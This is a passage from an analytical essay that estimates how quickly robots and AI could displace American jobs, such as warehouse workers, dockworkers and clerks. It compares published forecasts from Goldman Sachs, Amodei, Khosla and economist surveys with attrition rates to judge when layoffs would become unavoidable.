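The site could still avoid layoffs, because warehouse workers change employers much more often than they change occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab studied more than 35 million American profiles on Indeed and found that loading and stocking had the highest rate of job switching between 2022 and 2024. About one position in 30 went to a job switcher each month, or 40 percent a year. A warehouse that stopped hiring for a year could probably shrink by 30 percent through departures alone. If many warehouses did this at once, departing workers would have fewer jobs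 to move to, as with truck drivers who move between carriers.

Other employers will probably move more slowly than Amazon. Only 22 percent of hand laborers and material movers work in transportation and warehousing, while 35 percent work in retail, where a stockroom machine would stand idle for much of the day. BLS expects these occupations to add 288,900 jobs by 2035, mostly for stockers and order fillers, because shops need people to prepare online orders. Amazon hopes to avoid more than twice that many hires by 2033. The two numbers can be compatible, since Amazon's is measured against a future with less automation, but the growth BLS expects would have to come largely from other employers.

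### Ports

At American container ports, union contracts limit automation more than the age of the cranes does. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to the International Longshoremen's Association, which went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract its members ratified in February 2025 keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals through September 2030. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment on agreed terms, but according to press accounts, they must add workers when they add partly automated cranes.

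Under terms like these, a port can replace every crane that wears out without cutting the jobs the contract protects. If equipment lasts 16 years, a port would replace about three eighths of it over the six-year contract, though large quayside cranes often last longer. The date to watch is therefore October 2030, when a new contract could change the rules for every East and Gulf Coast port at once.

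Ports may automate slowly even where a union contract allows it. On the West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union accepted automation in 2008, yet only a handful of the terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated since. An operator usually has to rebuild the yard with new paving, power supply and stacking cranes while ships keep arriving. The cost per worker replaced is high, and an operator can recover it only with a great deal of traffic. When an operator does automate, most of the terminal changes within a few years, so the job losses are as concentrated as those at a telephone exchange.

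### Factory robots

Factories bought 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, and had about 4.66 million in use. The federation assumes that a robot works for 12 years, so those retired in 2024 were the ones installed in 2012, about 159,000. The identity for purchases then gives the rest:

542,000 bought = 159,000 retired + 383,000 added

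Seven of every ten new robots added to the number in use rather than replacing old ones. The rate at which old robots wear out therefore doesn't limit how many factories can buy. A factory can also put a robot on a line where people now work without replacing the line's other machines.

Robot makers could probably build more. Yearly installations of industrial robots have stayed between about 500,000 and 560,000 since 2021, which suggests that they are limited by demand. An industrial robot costs much less than fitting it to a task, which requires grippers, safety fences and programming. A car plant can spread that cost over thousands of identical welds a day, but a small factory that changes products every week cannot. Small bakeries have the same problem with vision systems.

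American factories installed about 34,000 robots in 2024. Even if none replaced an older robot and each displaced three workers, they would have removed about 100,000 jobs, or 0.8 percent of American manufacturing employment. The attrition rate among assemblers is about 12 times that. BLS expects production jobs to fall by only 0.4 percent by 2035. AI could increase job losses by making robots easier to program, which would cut the cost of fitting them to a task and make them practical for smaller factories.

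### Robots that makers do not yet build in quantity

Some work is not done by machines now, and no machine that could do it is available in large numbers. Home care aides help people wash, dress and get out of bed in homes not designed for machines. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that BLS expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035. Construction laborers carry, dig and clear on sites that change every day, and BLS expects employment of laborers and their helpers to grow 6 percent over the same decade. Excavators last about 10 years, but how often they are replaced has little effect on the jobs of the laborers who work beside them.

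Humanoid robots, which have arms, hands and usually legs, are the most discussed candidates for this work. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, many of them to laboratories, schools and shows. Production growth limits how fast such robots can displace workers, because hardly any are old enough to need replacing. If output is X₀ now and doubles every d years, it reaches X after

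d × log₂(X / X₀) years

Suppose robot output doubled to 26,000 in 2026 and keeps doubling every year. As an extreme case, suppose also that every robot goes to an American warehouse or stockroom and does one person's work.

| Year | Robots built | Total built since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 2028 | 104,000 | 182,000 |
| 2030 | 416,000 | 806,000 |
| 2031 | 832,000 | 1.6 million |
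| 2032 | 1.7 million | 3.3 million |
| 2033 | 3.3 million | 6.6 million |

Until 2030, the robots displace fewer people each year than leave the occupation, so employers only need to hire less. In 2031 they displace 832,000 people while about 760,000 leave, and layoffs begin. By 2033 there are nearly as many robots as there were workers in 2025. When replacement is limited by how fast robot production can grow, job loss can go unnoticed for years and then happen very fast, whereas replacement at a steady rate spreads it out.

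As with driverless trucks, the dates depend mostly on how fast output doubles. If output doubles every two years, it reaches 832,000 in 2036 instead of 2031.

Eight years of doubling would be very unusual for a machine with so many moving parts. Yearly installations of industrial robots took about ten years to grow by a factor of two and a half. The calculation also assumes that every robot in the world goes to American warehouses, though factories and other countries would compete for them, and that the robots can do the work.

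Home care would be automated later than warehousing even if the robots were good enough, because replacing each worker would cost more. If each client needs a robot that stays in the home, replacing an aide who visits four clients a day takes four robots, each idle most of the time. A robot that travelled between homes would avoid this, but it would need a vehicle and a way to get into each home.

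### Office jobs inside equipment-heavy industries

The answers to the three questions can differ between occupations in the same industry, and even within a single firm. A trucking company, for example, can buy software that assigns loads, answers customers and prepares documents while the same drivers keep driving the same trucks.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2025), in *AI and the Transportation Workforce*, looked for such jobs in American transportation and warehousing, which employed 5.1 million people in 2024. They split each occupation into tasks and scored how exposed each task was to AI. The largest highly exposed occupations were:

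- shipping, receiving and inventory clerks (111,000 workers)
- ticket agents and travel clerks (95,000)
- cargo and freight agents (89,000)
- dispatchers (84,500)

Together these make up about 7 percent of the industry's workforce. Every occupation had some tasks that were not highly exposed, and Bouquet and Sheffi expect AI to make most of these workers faster rather than replace them outright.

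Their scores come from two years of New York Times and Agence France-Presse articles, so they partly reflect which AI uses journalists write about. The list is still plausible, because all four jobs consist largely of reading, recording and passing on information. Dispatchers also deal with breakdowns, late deliveries and angry drivers, which software handles less well.

BLS projects the same split inside warehouses. It expects the number of shipping, receiving and inventory clerks across all industries to fall 7.6 percent by 2035, from 827,700 to 765,000, while the number of people who move the goods grows 4 percent. Anyone who forecasts job loss for "warehousing" or "trucking" as a whole from the service life of conveyors or trucks will miss the losses likely to come first.

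Some office work, such as paying out cash at a bank, also takes machines to automate. Banks bought cash machines decades ago, and many customers now pay by phone, so a bank that wants fewer tellers needs little new equipment. BLS expects the number of tellers to fall 13 percent by 2035.

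## What published forecasts imply per year

Most forecasts of AI job loss give a share of jobs and a date, while attrition is a share of the workforce per year. Suppose a forecaster expects a share x of the jobs to go within T years. The constant yearly decline that produces this total is

yearly decline = 1 − (1 − x)^(1/T)

If half of a group of jobs disappears in five years, the number of jobs falls 12.9 percent a year. The rate is 6.7 percent if the loss takes ten years and 3.4 percent if it takes twenty. Dividing 50 by five gives 10 percent, which is too low because each year's cut comes out of a smaller workforce.

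Real declines are uneven, so at least one year has a larger fall than the constant rate that would reach the same total. Employers will therefore have to lay people off in some year if the constant rate is above the layoff threshold, and may still do so if it is below but the cuts bunch together. In the nine-year trucking example, the constant rate is 16.4 percent, but the yearly cuts ranged from 9 to 31 percent of the remaining drivers.

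A forecast with no date doesn't imply a yearly rate. The Wall Street Journal asked a panel of economists whether AI would lead to net job losses. Five said it would, eight expected no change and two expected growth, but the question had no time horizon. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar explains that he was one of the five and was thinking of about 50 years. He expects people to work less mainly because they will be richer.

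The table converts seven forecasts for the United States into yearly figures. Tawil quotes the forecasts from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The forecast by the technology investor Vinod Khosla comes from Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave his on a podcast by Goldman Sachs, whose own forecast is also in the table. The last two rows come from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). They show the forecast fall in labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

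| Forecaster | Expected loss | Horizon | Yearly decline | Time allowed for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla | 80% of jobs | About 5 years, to 2030 | 27.5% | At most 5 years |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1 to 5 years | 50% to 12.9% | At most 1 to 5 years |
| Sanders's office | Nearly 100 million jobs | 10 years | 9.4% | At most 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 9% of workers displaced | 10 years | 0.9% | About 10 years |
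| Acemoglu | Less than 2 to 4% of jobs, after counting new ones | 5 years | Less than 0.4 to 0.8% | None given |
| Economists in the survey, if AI progress is rapid | Participation falls from 62.6% to 59.3% | 2025 to 2030 | 1.1% | Each respondent's own |
| Economists in the survey, overall view | Participation falls from 62.6% to 58.3% | 2025 to 2050 | 0.3% | Each respondent's own |

Khosla's forecast would require owners to replace equipment faster than normal. Acemoglu estimates that physical tasks make up about half of the work in the American economy. Even if software took over all the other half by 2030, three fifths of the physical work would still have to go to machines to reach 80 percent. Owners whose equipment lasts ten years normally replace only half of it in five.

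### Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's forecast appears in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In Tawil's summary, Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles, such as operating the new machines. He argues that AI, by contrast, has improved within a few years, threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. He also doubts that new jobs will fully make up for the losses.

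The forecast doesn't include the service life of machines, which is reasonable for work that people do on computers they already have. But its period of one to five years must cover both the time AI needs to become good enough and the time employers need to adopt it.

The benchmark attrition rate is higher for entry-level jobs than for a whole occupation, because people leave them by promotion as well as by quitting. If beginners stay for four years on average, a quarter of the posts fall vacant each year. An employer could then cut half of the jobs in five years without laying anyone off, by hiring about 12 beginners a year for every 100 jobs instead of 25. At that attrition rate, layoffs become unavoidable only if half the jobs go in less than about 2.4 years. Amodei's range therefore includes both mass layoffs and a long slowdown in hiring.

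The freeze depends on promotions continuing. If employers also need fewer senior staff, beginners will stay where they are and fewer posts will become vacant.

As a rough comparison, payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 show that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 19 percent behind employment in less exposed jobs in 43 months, or 5.7 percent a year. At that rate, the gap would take about 12 years to reach 50 percent, even if AI caused all of it. Amodei's slowest case is more than twice as fast.

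In a 2025 interview cited by Karger and colleagues, Amodei also suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Entry-level losses alone would not raise it that far. Karger and colleagues define white-collar jobs as business and analytical roles and put them at 20.4 percent of the labor force. Even if half of these jobs disappeared, including senior ones, and none of the workers who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise by about ten points. A broader definition of white-collar work would allow a larger rise, but reaching 20 percent would still require heavy losses among experienced workers.

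### Goldman Sachs: 9 percent in ten years

Goldman's newest figure, from December 2026, is a count of past layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that the bank's economists found 208,000 job cuts that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank's latest forecast is from October, when its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9 percent of workers could be displaced while firms adopt AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

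Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent, then applies the historical relation between productivity and job loss. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese financial news report by 赵, describes that relation. Each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology has raised the share of workers who leave their jobs by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and lowered hiring by about 0.2 points. Multiplying 0.6 by 15 gives the 9 percent, and multiplying 0.2 by 15 gives a further 3 percent loss of employment from slower hiring.

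Goldman Sachs assumes that wide adoption takes about ten years, so the 9 percent, or 15 million workers, comes to about 125,000 a month. This calculation doesn't use the service life of machines. The bank estimates that AI currently causes a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes many displaced workers who would move to other jobs, but displacement would still have to speed up a great deal to match the forecast.

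The assumed ten-year adoption period also affects how much unemployment would rise each year. In the past, a 1 percent productivity gain has temporarily raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, if a 15 percent gain were spread evenly over ten years, each year's gain would temporarily add about half a point. Over five years, each year's gain would add about one point. Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one point in any year, but that forecast depends on the adoption time he assumes.

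In August 2025 Goldman estimated that 6 to 7 percent of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. Goldman had already assumed a 15 percent productivity gain, so the increase to 9 percent must come from a higher estimate of the number of workers displaced per unit of productivity. The top of the earlier range, 14 percent over ten years, is only 1.5 percent a year.

Acemoglu has long doubted the more dramatic claims about AI, but his yearly rate is close to Goldman's. They disagree mostly about new jobs. Briggs points out that the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, as many as Goldman expects AI to displace. Acemoglu expects a net loss even in the next five years, and a larger one over 10 to 15 years if developers keep focusing on replacing workers rather than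 helping them. His near-term figure is low because most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications, which limits adoption.

Single occupations can decline much faster than an economy-wide rate of 0.9 percent. Briggs studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hardest, such as typists, travel agents and telephone operators. On average they lost about a quarter of their jobs in five years, or 5.6 percent a year. Photo processors lost almost 60 percent, or nearly 17 percent a year.

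A decline of 5.6 percent a year is below the attrition rate of most occupations, so employers could have managed it mainly by hiring less. Yet Briggs found that the share of workers leaving each year rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while hiring rates fell in 13, by 0.7 points. This is evidence that attrition doesn't stay constant while an occupation shrinks. Some of the extra departures were probably voluntary, since people have reason to quit an occupation with no future. Others may have come from offices that closed or automated all at once, as the telephone exchanges did. In American payroll data since 2022, by contrast, departures have fallen along with hiring.

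One explanation is that the economy has been healthy. Briggs found that for every additional point of national unemployment, the 25 occupations lost another 4 percent of their jobs over five years. A recession that added three points to unemployment would raise the average five-year loss to about 37 percent, or 8.8 percent a year. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year.

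### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public for forecasts. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than every customer service agent, paralegal, clerical worker and freelance software engineer at their jobs, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Robots can help in any home or factory.

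Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happens, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall to about 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, partly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050, an average of 400,000 a year. The gap in participation between the two scenarios is 2.2 percentage points in 2030 and 4.2 in 2050, so economists expect more than half of AI's effect in the first five years.

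Participation still counts people who have lost a job and are looking for another, so the fall in participation understates job loss. The economists expect unemployment of about 6 percent in the rapid scenario, up from 4 percent in 2025. With this rise included, the share of adults with a job would fall by roughly 1.5 percent a year until 2030.

Their forecasts for white-collar work are also far from Amodei's. Superforecasters, the most pessimistic group on this question, expect white-collar roles to shrink from 20.4 to 16 percent of the labor force by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Combined with their forecast for labor force participation, that implies about a third fewer white-collar workers per adult, a decline of 1.5 percent a year. The forecasts of AI insiders and policy experts imply a decline of about 1.1 percent a year by the same calculation. These rates are averages over 25 years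 for workers of all ages, so they could still be consistent with a much faster fall in junior jobs before 2030.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, or an aging population. The survey specified no adoption time or service life. Respondents read that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms and integration work could delay its use. Two respondents with the same forecast may therefore have assumed quite different delays.

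Electric motors, cars and PCs were machines that somebody had to buy. A respondent who assumes the same delays for AI agents is including time spent waiting for equipment that office work does not need.

The sample is small and selective. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists were among the well-known ones the researchers had tried to recruit. The respondents were also very unsure about rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists' 80 percent range for participation in 2050 was 45.5 to 61 percent. The lower end means a fall of 1.3 percent a year for 25 years.

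### The argument that diffusion takes decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slow. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes the four stages of this change. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people and firms adopt the products, and then organizations, laws and habits change to make full use of them.

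Each stage depends on the one before it, and developers also need to learn from real use to improve the next generation. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training. Waymo's cars needed many years on real roads, because nobody could simulate everything that happens there. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work resembles driving more than chess. Much of what employees know is unwritten, and companies keep other knowledge secret.

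They add that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, because the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional practice. Testing has to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no service life and say only that adoption will take "decades". They also don't estimate what share of jobs will be lost, since they expect more and more people to work at instructing and checking AI. If half of a group of jobs disappeared over 30 years, the decline would be 2.3 percent a year, about the rate at which people retire. Employers could manage a decline that slow almost entirely through retirements.

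### Replies to the slow view

Software automation removes the part of the historical delay that came from equipment. An AI agent may also be able to use the same screens and documents as the employee, whereas earlier technologies required employers to redesign the job. This is the strongest argument against expecting a similar delay in office work, but employers would still bear the cost of fitting AI to each firm. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab told the New York Times that hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite AI's low price in support of their own view, since AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, which cost far more.

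New firms can avoid the slowest stage, reorganization, because they have nothing to reorganize. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which did not wait for taxi companies to change or for taxi laws to allow it. A company selling AI bookkeeping could similarly take clients from accountants who are still redesigning their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation, liability and customers' caution will restrain such firms too. That is persuasive for medicine and much of law, but hardly for copywriting or routine translation, where mistakes rarely harm anyone and no license is required. Robotaxis show that a new firm can grow quickly even in a tightly regulated business, but only after years of testing.

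Capabilities have also improved faster than most people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

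Todd's scoring covers capability and revenue more than jobs, probably because the capability and revenue forecasts have come due. Laboratories publish test scores and companies report revenue every few months, but most job forecasts run to 2030 or later, and no official series counts the jobs lost to AI. Revenue is a loose guide to employment. Revenue of $100 billion would pay only about 690,000 employees who each cost $145,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of the American total, and it comes from customers worldwide, many of whom use AI to do more work rather than to employ fewer people.

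The results are a good reason to put the probability of rapid progress above the 12.6 percent that superforecasters gave it in Karger's survey. But the survey also shows that this would change economists' job forecasts only a little. If the economists raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and lowered the chance of slow progress by as much, their expected participation rate in 2030 would fall by only about 0.8 points, or a quarter of a percent of the labor force a year. Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement over the long run comes from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from views of how soon it will arrive.

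Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT who studies automation costs, said on Goldman's podcast that adoption will take much longer than the growth in capabilities because of the last mile of deployment. Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, accepted that new technologies sometimes take decades to raise productivity but said, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time."

### Leicht's two phases

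Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that both sides could be right, one after the other. In the first phase, AI does particular tasks better or more cheaply than people, who move to the tasks it cannot do. Cheaper work attracts more customers, so employment holds up overall, although some people lose their jobs. The second phase begins when AI agents can run whole lines of work without people in so many fields that displaced workers have few other jobs to move to.

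Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the two phases, because training AI for work with no clear measure of success is hard and expensive, dealing with the physical world is difficult, and political opposition will slow the spread of firms run by agents. He doesn't give a service life or a share of jobs.

The timing of job losses matters. If a group of jobs shrank by 0.9 percent a year for five years, Goldman's pace, and then by 6.7 percent a year for another five, about a third of the jobs would be gone after ten years. The formula would give a constant decline of 3.8 percent a year, which is too high for the first five years and much too low for the next five. In those later years, programming, with attrition of about 5 percent, would pass its layoff threshold.

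Leicht argues that governments will see stable employment during the first phase and may conclude that warnings of mass displacement were wrong, just when they should be preparing for it. He wants them to collect better data on how companies use AI to automate work, including the business use that AI developers' published figures leave out. Forecasters need the same data, because five years of stable employment would be consistent with both Leicht's account and the view that AI is a normal technology.
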